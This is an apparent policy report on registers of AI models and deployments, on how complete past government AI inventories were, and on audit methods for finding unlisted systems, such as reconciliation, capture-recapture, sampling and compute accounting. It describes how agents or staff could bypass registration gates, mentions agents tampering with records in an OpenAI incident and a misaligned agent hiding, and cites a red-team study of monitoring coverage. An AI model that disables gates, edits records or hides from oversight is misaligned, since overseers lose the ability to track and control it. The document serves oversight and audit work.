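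### Whether California's newer measures would produce a list

California passed two more AI laws in September 2026. They set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates the registry, which will list the people and firms that do the auditing but not the systems they audit.

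The verification framework comes from SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the July version of the bill, describes standards that an auditor would use to assess whether a given AI system complies with state law or substantially exceeds its requirements. That version did not require developers to declare all their systems, and it created no liability merely for failing to meet a standard.

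The same analysis quotes an Anthropic proposal for compulsory independent evaluation. Evaluators would receive the company's unredacted risk report and system cards, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Evaluators could use those questions to ask for an inventory, but the proposed access rights don't include one.

Later that month, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines in May and December 2027 for officials to implement the new auditor laws. Governor Newsom also asked for advice on whether to place verifiers inside large developers, require independent verification of their safety documents, and widen the definition of a reportable incident. Existing law didn't require any of these measures.

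The resulting recommendations came out in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them as state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. The summary mentions no register of models or deployments, though several of the proposals would be difficult to carry out without one. Officials can't order a company to shut down an internal model they don't know about, and to cap AI-driven research they would need to know which models were doing it.

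On December 7, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to strengthen SB 53. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) would require developers to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. They would also have to report incidents like those of the summer within 24 hours. The strongest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, even if they sell nothing.

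The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Its published summary doesn't include a list of systems, but a duty to assess every frontier model before internal use would require a company to keep track of those models. An evaluator could compare the assessments with the models staff were using, if the final law gave evaluators access to the company's job logs and hardware records.

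## Keeping a register of AI systems, and how complete past registers were

The Californian bill would in effect require keeping track of models. The usual tool for this is a register, a maintained list of models or deployments. A company can keep its own, or an authority can collect entries from many organisations. New York's planned register will list developers rather than systems. A register can supply a denominator only if few systems are missing from it. Public bodies have kept AI registers for several years, and auditors and journalists have found large gaps in them.

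### What a register entry should contain

The example developer runs 25 sets of weights in 60 deployments, so it needs two lists, one of weights and one of deployments. Each deployment entry points to the weights it uses. Filtering the deployment list by permission would give the 12 deployments that can change training code.

Every entry needs an identifier that stays the same when staff rename the model. Without one, a reader can easily count the same model twice, as with "Model 3 Early" and Mythos 5.2. US federal agencies have to publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, with an ID for each, but FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that some agencies don't maintain the IDs. When they don't, outsiders can't reliably follow an entry from one year to the next.

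The entry should also include a hash of the weights, a short string that software computes from a file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing a single number gives a different one. An auditor can compute the hash of a running model and check that it matches the entry. But the hash doesn't show how much the model has changed, since a slight loss of precision and a month of retraining both produce a new string. The entry therefore has to name the parent model and describe the change.

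Here is an entry for one of the 12 deployments that can change training code:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deployment | D-041 |
| Weights | W-17, hash beginning 9f3c71 |
| Parent model | W-09, from pretraining run P-1 |
| Change made | Fine-tuned on the company's own training code, with fewer refusals |
| Compute used for the change | 4 × 10²³ operations |
| Tools and permissions | Can read and edit training code and start jobs on up to 64 chips |
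| Safeguards | Logs of all runs, and human approval for edits to the main version |
| Owner | Head of training infrastructure, by name |
| Users | 140 engineers and one other agent, D-022 |
| Start date | October 12, 2026 |
| Date registered | October 19, 2026 |
| End date | None, still in use |
| Assessment relied on | None. The published report covers only the released weights in external deployments |
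| Next review | January 11, 2027, or before any new permission |

The "None" beside "Assessment relied on" is the most useful part of this entry. The company can calculate its coverage by counting the entries with a current assessment, but only if owners can enter "None" when they don't have one. If the form required a link, an owner might link to the closest available report, and the deployment would look tested.

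D-022 appears among the users because it can give D-041 instructions, so a count for sabotage should include it too.

The entry has separate dates for starting and registering because D-041 ran unlisted for a week. If the company starts 10 deployments a month and registers them three weeks late on average, about seven are running unlisted at any moment (10 × 21/30). That estimate leaves out deployments that nobody ever registers.

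The company also needs a written rule on when to make separate entries. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the AI inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One entry combined three uses of a tool that selects tax returns to audit, one for research and two for enforcement in different units. GAO thought these should be separate entries because each could affect different taxpayers. The IRS disagreed because all three had a similar goal. Readers need to know which rule an agency followed to interpret its total number of entries.

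The register should also keep entries for retired systems and list the systems that staff considered but left out, with the reason for each. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether staff judged a missing system out of scope or never thought of it.

### A register as a record or as a gate

In the simplest register, teams report the systems they run and someone maintains the list. Starting one takes little work. At two hours an entry, the example developer could describe its 60 deployments in 120 hours, about three weeks of one person's time.

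Keeping the record accurate is harder, because busy teams gain little by updating it. In 2025, after staff cuts, the IRS suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries and accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials told GAO they preferred a partial entry to none. Such entries are enough for counting systems, but they don't contain enough information to judge a system's risk.

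Whatever its quality, a record contains only what somebody chose to report. A gate changes this by making registration a condition of running:

1. A team submits an entry, and the register issues an approval tied to the hash of the weights.
2. Before loading any weights, the serving software, which runs models for users, computes their hash and looks for a valid approval.
3. If there is no approval, or it has expired, the software refuses to load the weights and logs the attempt.
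4. A separate check covers permissions. The system that controls access to the training code admits only deployments whose entries include that access.

Without the fourth step, a team could register W-17 as a calendar assistant and later connect it to the training code, and the gate would check only that its hash was approved.

If a gate blocks unregistered models from running, an auditor can check whether anything can run outside the gate instead of whether the list is complete. This is usually easier. A company might have hundreds of variants but only a handful of computing clusters and cloud accounts, and someone pays a bill for each cluster or account. The auditor can visit the clusters one by one and try to load an unregistered model.

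People can bypass a gate in several ways. A researcher may run a model on a rented cloud machine, or inside a training job that generates text without the serving software. Staff may create one broad entry, such as "research models, various", and run dozens of variants under it. Engineers also tend to add an emergency override, which can stay on for months, like the flag that switched off Anthropic's filters on contractor chats.

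One of the example developer's 12 most privileged AI agent deployments could also disable the gate if they can edit the repository that holds its code. The company should therefore keep the gate's code and approval keys where no agent can change them.

Gates also cause more disruption and delay than records. If the register goes offline, the serving software must either refuse every model, which could take down the public chatbot, or accept every model, which lets people bypass the gate. A stored copy of recent approvals would cover short outages. Hashing a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, though 100 machines working on separate pieces could finish in about 10 seconds.

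The most serious drawback is the burden on research. A training run may save a new checkpoint every hour, and researchers need to try many of them. If each one required a full entry, researchers would soon find ways to avoid the gate. Software could automatically create a temporary entry that records the checkpoint's hash, parent, user and time. A checkpoint with only a temporary entry would have no access to sensitive tools, and the entry would expire after, say, 72 hours. Anyone who wanted to keep using the model after that would have to complete the full entry.

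It makes sense to start with a record, since a gate needs a list to check against, and then add gates where an unlisted system could do the most damage. The example developer would first gate access to the training code, then the public serving system.

### Whether a full list is a security risk

A complete register would help a thief by showing which weights are the most capable, where they are stored and which deployments have the fewest safeguards. A misaligned agent could use the same information to find a good place to hide.

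Criminal investigators at the IRS raised a version of this objection. They told GAO they might have left some AI tools off the inventory because listing them would have revealed sensitive information to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested that they describe such tools only in general terms in the main inventory and keep a separate, more detailed one for themselves.

A developer could do the same. The main list would hold identifiers, hashes, owners and dates, and a second list that few people can open would hold the permissions and storage locations. A hash is fairly safe to share, because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. An auditor could count the systems from the main list and ask to see the details of a sample.

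The objection is therefore a good reason to restrict access to the register's entries, but not to leave systems out. An intruder who has broken into the company may be able to find its models anyway, and without a register the company would struggle to work out what the intruder had taken.

Secrecy limits what the public can learn. In December 2024 the IRS had 107 AI uses on its internal inventory and published 49 of them, or 46%. This broke no rules, because the IRS was allowed to withhold sensitive uses, some research and some common commercial products. But a reader who took the public list as the denominator would have missed more than half of the uses. An organisation can prevent this mistake by publishing the number of entries it has withheld.

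### How much public registers have missed

Measuring how complete a register was requires a better count of what should have been on it, and most registers have no such count. The table gives the clearest cases available.

| Register | Listed | Known to exist | Share listed | Source of the second number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California agencies, January 2025 | 0 high-risk systems | At least 1 | 0% | Journalists, and the state's next inventory |
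| IRS, August 2022 | 10 AI uses | At least 53 | At most 19% | GAO's comparison of start dates with later inventories |
| Small Business Administration, 2024 | 0 AI uses | 21 | 0% | An internal list that GAO obtained |
| NASA, 2024 | 18 AI uses | About 425 | About 4% | NASA's next inventory, assuming little change in use |
| New York City employers, 2024 | 18 with published audits | Unknown | Unknown | No count of employers the law covered |
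| UK government tools, January 2025 | 33 records | Unknown | Unknown | No count of tools that needed a record |

California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems shows that a count can be useless even when the response rate is high. State law requires the inventory every year and covers systems that help make decisions with serious effects on people's lives. For the first one, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies (97%) replied, and none reported a high-risk system.

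Journalists already knew of counterexamples. Johnson notes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the prison system had used COMPAS, which scores inmates, for at least a decade. The employment department had used a fraud detection system that paused benefits for 600,000 people in late 2020. When a reporter asked about such systems, the state's chief technology officer acknowledged the limits of the exercise, saying "I only know what they report back up to us" (CalMatters, *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*).

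The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), published in June, lists six systems in use, one in development and one that the state university had abandoned. The six include COMPAS and a fraud detection system at the employment department. Better reporting clearly explains at least part of the rise from zero to six.

The department said it had found more systems by questioning agencies more closely. However, the inventory describes follow-up meetings only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. These meetings helped six agencies withdraw seven systems, including a tool that analyses proposed laws, on the grounds that they didn't meet the legal definition. The inventory describes no comparable check on the roughly 165 agencies that reported nothing. The process was therefore better at removing wrong entries than at finding missing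 ones. The department did publish the agencies' reasons for each withdrawal, so readers can judge those decisions.

### What the federal inventories missed

The latest federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Government Executive calculates a 105% rise from 1,757 the year before, whereas FedScoop reports a rise of nearly 70%, which implies an earlier total of about 2,100. Agencies probably added entries for 2024 after the first release, so the baseline depends on when the entries were counted.

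Nor does the rise show how much more AI the government is using. NASA accounted for 407 of the additional uses, and a spokeswoman attributed its increase to changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, rather than to any major change in actual use. Figures that GAO compiled for earlier years show similar swings:

| Agency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 33 | 18 | 425 |
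| Department of Energy | 178 | 79 | 340 |

The Department of Energy probably did not abandon more than half its AI in one year and then quadruple it in the next. When asked whether the government-wide increase came from better reporting or new uses, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said it was probably both and also cited NASA.

GAO's work on the IRS gives a firmer measurement because it dates the start of each use. The IRS listed 10 AI uses in its first public inventory in August 2022. GAO later identified another 43 that had begun before then but didn't enter the internal inventory until 2023 or later, so the first inventory listed 10 of at least 53. Some of the 43 may not have counted as AI under the rules of the time, which would raise the share listed, while any undiscovered uses would lower it.

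The IRS inventory grew to 126 active uses by June 2025, but new entries could still be very late. The agency began work in November 2022 on a system to look for possible insider threats among its staff, but didn't list it until June 2025. GAO also found tools that were missing from the inventory, including several that help build criminal cases. The investigators responsible said they planned to submit seven more.

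In 2024, the Small Business Administration had an internal inventory of 21 AI uses, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* (May 2026). The agency had announced on its website that it would release an inventory in December 2024, but it released none until March 2026. Officials couldn't explain why, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented their decisions. Some of the 21 uses had never gone into operation, so the unpublished inventory covered fewer than 21 working systems.

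A register can also list a system but give the wrong status. FedScoop reports that the immigration agency ICE listed a translation service as not yet deployed, then changed the entry to give a start date of June 2025. Anyone counting active systems from the earlier version would have missed it. FedScoop also reports that the news site 404 Media revealed ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, before the Department of Homeland Security added it to the inventory.

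GAO found such errors in earlier inventories too. In its review of the inventories for 2022, 15 of 20 had incomplete or inaccurate data. That figure covers the quality of the entries and doesn't estimate how many AI uses were missing.

### New York City's hiring law and the UK register

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an audit of how the tools treat different racial groups and sexes. These audits work as an informal register of the tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators found that 18 of the 391 employers they checked had posted an audit.

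The compliance rate was somewhere between 4.6%, if all 391 employers used tools that the law covers, and 100%, if only the 18 that had complied did. The investigators couldn't narrow this range because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and those that decide it doesn't are not required to say so. The investigators called the result "null compliance" because the absence of an audit doesn't prove a violation. By early November 2024, researchers had collected 116 published audits, but the denominator, the number of audits the law required, was still unknown.

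The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how well the city enforced the law. His office's audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's inspectors had found only one at the same companies.

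The city also keeps a list of the algorithmic tools that its own agencies use. A state audit in August 2026 found that the city relies on the agencies to report them, according to City & State (2026). The city responded that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. That number is only a numerator, so it doesn't show what share of the agencies' tools the city had found.

In the UK, public bodies publish records of their algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. A 2023 National Audit Office survey found that 32 of 87 public bodies had already deployed AI. The two figures can't be combined into a completeness rate, because one body may have many tools and the standard doesn't require a record for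 every tool.

### Why systems go missing

Some systems are missing because definitions are narrow. Federal rules generally exempt basic and applied research, so hundreds of NASA projects could stay off the list. The rules also change from year to year. Agencies had to list every regression model, a common statistical tool, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024. The federal "high-impact" category, which brings extra safety duties, applies only if AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this could be very hard to determine. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI played any part in the decision.

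When organisations judge their own scope, a narrow definition covers even fewer systems. Federal agencies presumed 110 uses to be high-impact and then decided that they weren't. In April 2026, around the deadline for making high-impact uses comply with the safety rules or stopping them, several agencies changed their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label. The changes may have been correct, but the agencies that made them were also responsible for the extra work that the label requires.

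An organisation also has little to lose by leaving a system out. When six Californian agencies failed to answer the first survey, the technology department planned to contact their executives. GAO recommended that the Small Business Administration write procedures after the agency went years without publishing an inventory. New York City can fine employers, but the threat is weak if inspectors find only one in 17 problems. Listing a system, by contrast, can bring paperwork, safety duties and critical press coverage.

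The most easily fixed cause of incomplete registers is that nobody has the job of looking for AI systems. From 2021 to 2023 the Small Business Administration, having asked only its own technology office, believed it had no AI uses to report. It had been using machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans. At the IRS, procurement staff hadn't reviewed existing contracts for AI, and officials responsible for the contract with the identity-checking company ID.me didn't know that the company was using AI, so the system could go unlisted without anyone hiding it.

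New York City's enforcement had a similar weakness. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) lists poor complaint handling and limited proactive enforcement among the comptroller's main findings. Applicants can't easily complain about a tool they don't know is being used. According to the comptroller's summary, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

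### How far this evidence applies to AI developers

The percentages in these cases shouldn't be applied to AI developers. Auditors and journalists tend to investigate registers that already look suspicious, so the known gaps are probably larger than average. Public registers mostly count uses or tools, each of which can be much broader than a single deployment. Many of the systems on them are simple scoring formulas rather than large models.

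A developer has some advantages over California in keeping a register. California had to survey about 200 separate organisations, many of which buy their software from outside companies. A developer trains its own models and runs most of them on computers it controls or rents, so it can fill in much of the register automatically and block unregistered models from being served. A missing entry is also harder to excuse when the developer's job scheduler has a record of the model running.

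Other differences make a developer's task harder. The IRS started 84 AI uses in three years, but a research team may create that many variants in a few weeks. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy that a tax agency doesn't have.

The causes of the gaps in past registers apply to AI developers better than the numbers do. Developers decide for themselves what counts as a deployment, just as Californian agencies decide which systems are high-risk. No current law penalises a developer merely for leaving an internal model off a list. It is therefore reasonable to expect a developer's first self-reported count to be too low and to rise when someone starts asking questions, though the public cases don't show by how much.

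Outsiders could also expose mistakes in the public registers. GAO could read the IRS's internal inventories and interview the officials responsible for missing tools, and journalists could compare California's answers with the state's earlier publications. An AI developer's internal register might have gaps just as large, but few outsiders have the access needed to find them.

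## Checking a register against other records

An auditor with access to a company's internal records can check a register in either direction. In vouching, the auditor starts from an entry in the register and looks for the system it describes, to confirm that the system exists. In tracing, the auditor starts from independent evidence of a system, such as a record of a job on the company's chips, and looks for the matching entry. Only tracing tests the denominator, because vouching cannot reveal a system missing from the register.

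To vouch for D-041, the deployment in the sample register entry, an auditor would find it running, compute the hash of its weights, and check that its tools match those listed. To trace, the auditor might pick an edit made to the training code last Tuesday, identify the deployment that made it, and look for that deployment in the register.

Vouching is still worth doing because entries for retired deployments can inflate coverage. Suppose a company has 48 live deployments on its register and has tested 10 of them, or 21%. If the register also lists 10 retired deployments as live, and the company had tested all of those, coverage appears to be 34% (20 of 58 entries).

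### How financial auditors look for missing entries

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, separates existence (the listed assets and debts are real) from completeness (the accounts include everything they should). It also has auditors consider whether a test can detect overstatement or understatement.

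Which of these errors is more likely depends on the company's motives. A company that wants to look richer might invent assets and leave out debts, so auditors look for false entries among the assets and missing ones among the debts. A register of AI systems is more like a list of debts, because each entry can lead to tests, paperwork and awkward questions.

Auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, according to *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For unpaid bills, the standard suggests looking at later cash payments. Suppose a company receives $2 million of goods in December, leaves the bill out of its year-end accounts, and pays it in January. Checking the listed bills would never reveal the omission, but an auditor who checks what each January payment was for will find a December debt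 missing from the year-end accounts.

This works because somebody had to create the payment record for another reason. An AI deployment that was running on September 30 might likewise appear in October's cloud invoice, a request for more storage, or an engineer's complaint that it had stopped working. An auditor checking the register for September 30 should therefore read October's records too.

The PCAOB says that inquiry alone, such as asking staff, doesn't provide sufficient evidence, and that evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence only from inside it. Its *AS 2310* covers confirmation, in which an auditor writes directly to an outside party. Confirmation can test, among other things, whether the company has recorded all its debts.

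An AI auditor could write to every cloud company the developer uses and ask for a list of all the accounts it bills to the developer. This is better than giving the company a list to confirm, because a company asked about three accounts may confirm those three and not mention a fourth.

### Which records to trace from

Developers already keep several records that can reveal an unregistered system, but each has blind spots.

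| Record | What it can reveal | Systems it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Serving logs | Models that answered requests through the company's serving software | Models running inside training jobs or on separate machines, and deployments with logging switched off |
| Job schedulers | Work that ran on shared computing clusters | Models on computers outside the scheduler, and deployments that share a job with something else |
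| Weight storage | Saved sets of weights, including unused ones | Copies on other disks, and extra deployments of weights already on the list |
| Access permissions | Agents with their own accounts for sensitive systems | Agents that use an employee's account, and deployments without sensitive access |
| Internal billing | Teams and projects that paid for computing, including rented machines | Small deployments within a large budget, and use that nobody charges for |
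| Code repositories | Prompts, tool connections and settings that staff saved | Deployments that someone set up by hand or from a personal file |

If a researcher runs a model inside a training job under their own account, the model could be missing from the serving logs, access permissions and code repositories, but it would probably still appear in the scheduler and the bill. An auditor should therefore choose records that different people keep for different purposes. Billing records are especially useful because finance staff want the costs to add up, whether or not anybody has told the safety team about a model.

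The records used to check a register also need checking. When auditors use information that a company produced, the PCAOB requires them to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that it is. Auditors could test AI records by planting a few harmless deployments in different parts of the company, with senior management's permission but without telling the people who keep the records. If a planted deployment on the research cluster appears in neither the scheduler nor the bill, the auditor knows that both records can miss deployments there.

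Agents may also tamper with records, as some did during OpenAI's July incident. An auditor should give more weight to records that no agent can edit.

Companies may object that a scheduler's records would reveal what they are training. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only some members of an audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Comparing the register with the scheduler's records requires little more than identifiers, hashes, dates and locations, so the company could hide the other columns. The auditor should extract the data or watch someone do it, because a company that prepares the extract alone could also remove rows.

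### How to reconcile two lists

Reconciliation means comparing two or more independently made records of the same thing and explaining every mismatch. For a register of deployments it has five steps:

1. **Freeze a date.** Both lists must describe the same moment or period. Otherwise a deployment that started after one list and before the other would look like an omission.
2. **Match identifiers.** Use hashes, account numbers and job numbers where possible, because staff rename models. Record any match that rests on judgement.
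3. **Classify the mismatches.** A deployment may be only in the register, only in the other record, or in both with different details.
4. **Explain each mismatch, with evidence.** If a team says that a deployment was a brief test, the job record should show when it stopped.
5. **Report the residual**, which is whatever remains unexplained, along with the number of mismatches of each kind.

The check works best on a past date chosen without warning. The PCAOB cautions that people may carry out a process differently when an auditor is watching, and a team that knew the date could register its forgotten deployments beforehand.

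Suppose the example developer has 60 deployments on September 30, although nobody at the company knows the total. Its register has 51 entries, but three of those deployments ended before that date, which leaves 48. The serving logs for September contain 47 names, but two are old names for deployments that also appear under new ones, which leaves 45. Matching the two lists gives this result:

| Where the deployment appears | Number | Explanation |
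|---|---|---|
| Register and logs | 40 | The records match |
| Register only | 8 | Five ran on rented machines that don't feed the main logs, and three received no requests in September |
| Logs only | 5 | Two were new and awaiting registration, two belonged to teams that thought another entry covered them, and one remains unexplained |

The register omitted 5 of the 45 deployments in the logs, or 11%, and the residual is the one omission that remains unexplained. The company should report both numbers, because the residual alone would make the register look more complete than it was, and a deployment omitted for a good reason still may not have been tested.

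The reason for an omission also matters. In financial audits, the PCAOB distinguishes errors from fraud and says that finding fraud ordinarily calls for broader reconsideration. A team that left out a model because it misunderstood the rules only needs to add the entry, but if a team disguised its model as a storage job, the auditor should also doubt that team's other entries.

A reconciliation goes out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when key assumptions no longer hold. If the example developer starts 10 deployments a month, the September reconciliation will be missing about 20 by the end of November. Software could compare the lists every night, and people could investigate the new mismatches.

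### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists often have to estimate a population they can't count directly. They might catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If 20 of the next 50 fish they catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the population, so the lake has about 250 fish. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the simplest form of a method called capture-recapture. For two lists, it is

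estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) ÷ number on both lists.

The same formula applies to deployments. The example developer has 48 in its register, 45 in its logs and 40 in both, so the two lists together contain 48 + 45 − 40 = 53 different deployments. The estimated total is 48 × 45 ÷ 40 = 54, which suggests only one deployment is missing from both lists.

In fact, seven are missing. Both lists missed one by chance, and the other six run on a research cluster that neither list covers. Those six therefore had no effect on the estimate, which is exactly right for the 54 deployments outside the cluster.

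The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that a deployment on one is no more or less likely to be on the other. Here the same product team runs the serving software and maintains the register, and it never asked the researchers what they were using. The register contains 80% of the 60 deployments and the logs contain 75%. If the lists were independent, about 60% of the deployments (0.8 × 0.75), or 36, would be on both, and the formula would give 48 × 45 ÷ 36 = 60. The real overlap was 40 because both lists left out the same six.

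This can be a serious error even when the lists cover most deployments. Together, the two lists contain 88% of the company's deployments, but if all six deployments on the research cluster can change training code, the lists contain at most half of the deployments with that permission.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If one list mostly covers public products and the other mostly covers internal tools, few deployments will be on both. Two lists of 30 with only five in common would give an estimate of 180 for a company with 60 deployments. Failed matches also raise the estimate. If the auditor missed four of the 40 matches because the names differed, the estimate would rise from 54 to 60, which would equal the true total only by coincidence.

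### What a third list can add

A third list helps most if it covers places that the first two miss. Suppose the finance department's billing records include the research cluster and identify 50 deployments. Of these, 45 are on at least one of the other lists and five are new, so the company now knows of 58. Treating the original 53 as one list and the billing records as another gives an estimated total of 53 × 50 ÷ 45, or about 59.

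The third list can also show that the first two aren't independent. The 50 deployments in the billing records divide as follows:

| | In serving logs | Not in serving logs |
|---|---|---|
| In register | 34 | 7 |
| Not in register | 4 | 5 |

The register misses 9 of these 50 deployments (18%) and the logs miss 12 (24%). If the two lists were independent, about 4.3% of the 50 (0.18 × 0.24), or roughly two deployments, would be missing from both, but five are. With such small numbers, the difference could be partly due to chance. It is still good reason to distrust the estimate of 54 and to find out what the five have in common, in this case the research cluster.

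A third list that misses the same deployments could mislead the company further. If the product team produced another list of 45 deployments, all of them already known, the formula would give 53 × 45 ÷ 45 = 53, and the company might conclude from the agreement among the three lists that it had found everything. The company can safely say that it has at least as many deployments as it has found and correctly matched. Any higher figure depends on assumptions about how people made the lists.

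### How much a random sample can show

An auditor can also trace a random sample of jobs to the register. Suppose the scheduler ran 50,000 jobs in September. The auditor samples 100 of them and finds that every one belongs to a registered deployment.

If a fraction u of all the jobs were unregistered, the chance of drawing 100 registered ones would be about (1 − u)¹⁰⁰. At u = 3% that chance is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 3% of the jobs were unregistered, which could still be about 1,500 of the 50,000.

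A useful approximation for samples with no failures is that the 95% upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size:

| Jobs in the sample, all registered | 95% upper limit | Unregistered jobs that could remain out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 1,500 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 500 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 150 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 50 |

If only one job is unregistered, the auditor would need to check 47,500 of the 50,000 jobs to have a 95% chance of including it.

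A limit on the number of jobs also does little to narrow down the number of deployments. The 1,500 jobs could all come from one deployment, or from hundreds that ran a few jobs each. A deployment that ran only one job in September, perhaps to edit the training code, has a 0.2% chance of appearing in a sample of 100.

The PCAOB tells auditors to examine every item for which sampling would be too risky. It says they may need a smaller sample of the remaining items if they group similar ones together. For AI jobs, this would mean checking every job that touched the training code and sampling the rest by cluster or type of permission.

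An auditor can often check every record instead of a sample. The PCAOB gives automation as one reason to examine a whole population, and a computer can easily compare 50,000 job numbers with a register. Sampling is better kept for slower checks, such as whether a deployment's actual tools match those listed in its register entry.

Missing records weaken the result considerably. The PCAOB advises auditors to consider whether their conclusion would still hold if every item they couldn't examine turned out to be wrong. If three of the 100 jobs had no surviving logs and the auditor counted them as unregistered, the upper limit would rise from about 3% to 7.6%, or roughly 3,800 jobs.

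These calculations apply only if every job had a chance of selection. If the research cluster has its own scheduler, its jobs can't enter the sample, and even a check of all 50,000 listed jobs would miss them. An auditor might notice the missing cluster by comparing the company's total computing capacity with its declared use. The 3% limit also doesn't apply if the company picks the 100 jobs, because an auditor can't project results from hand-picked jobs to the whole population.

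### Published checks at AI developers

The executive summary of METR's spring assessment of four companies doesn't mention comparing a list of models with other records. Anthropic's widened search of its transcripts was closer to tracing, though the company was looking for incidents rather than unlisted systems.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) set out to estimate the share of agentic inference that OpenAI monitored. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. It puts the eligible share of internal agent traffic from the stronger models through another interface, the Responses API, at roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty.

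These figures measure how much of the inference traffic is covered. To find unregistered deployments, OpenAI would need to group the traffic by deployment and compare the result with a register. Without naming any models, it could publish how many deployments are on each list, how many are on both and how many are unexplained.

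## Using compute records to look for unreported training and use

In the reconciliation example, the register and the serving logs both missed the research cluster, but the finance department had been paying for it. Computing leaves this kind of trace because somebody has to buy the chips, buildings and electricity it needs. With a compute account, an auditor can check whether a company's declared training and inference add up to the work its chips did.

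*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares computing power with the other resources an AI developer needs. Data and algorithms are hard to account for because they take up little physical space. Electricity needs large equipment but has many other uses. High-end AI chips are specialised and bulky, and large-scale AI development needs thousands of them for months.

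### The compute balance

A common estimate of the computing that a training run needs is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the individual numbers in a model's weights. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to produce an output, and training takes about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.)

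The compute account for a period is then

capacity available = declared training + declared inference + idle or lost capacity + residual.

Take a company with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 90 days they could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or recovering from faults, so suppose they achieve 40% of that, or about 3.1 × 10²⁶. The company's account might look like this:

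| Entry | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|
| Capacity available | 77.8 |
| Idle or lost | 46.7 |
| Work delivered | 31.1 |
| Declared training | 18.0 |
| Declared inference | 12.0 |
| Residual | 1.1 |

If the measurement of delivered work could be wrong by up to 5%, the error could be as large as about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The residual is smaller than that, so measurement error alone might explain it. The auditor would have noticed an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations, because it would have raised the residual to 11.1 × 10²⁵, about seven times the maximum error, but an undeclared run of 10²⁵ operations would not stand out.

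Fine-tuning uses far too little compute to detect this way. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/26,000 of the error. Eight of the company's chips could do it in just over two days.

Most deployments are also too small to detect this way. A 100-billion-parameter model that handles a billion tokens a day uses about 1.8 × 10²² operations in 90 days, at two operations per parameter per token. The error is about 860 times larger, so all 12 of the example developer's deployments that can change training code could together use only a small fraction of it. A compute account can therefore put an upper limit on undeclared training, but it can't be used to count fine-tunes, forks or deployments.

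The entry for idle or lost capacity needs as much checking as the declared work. Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, an error of two percentage points changes the figure for delivered work by 5%. If the company reported 40% when the true figure was 45%, the account would omit 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

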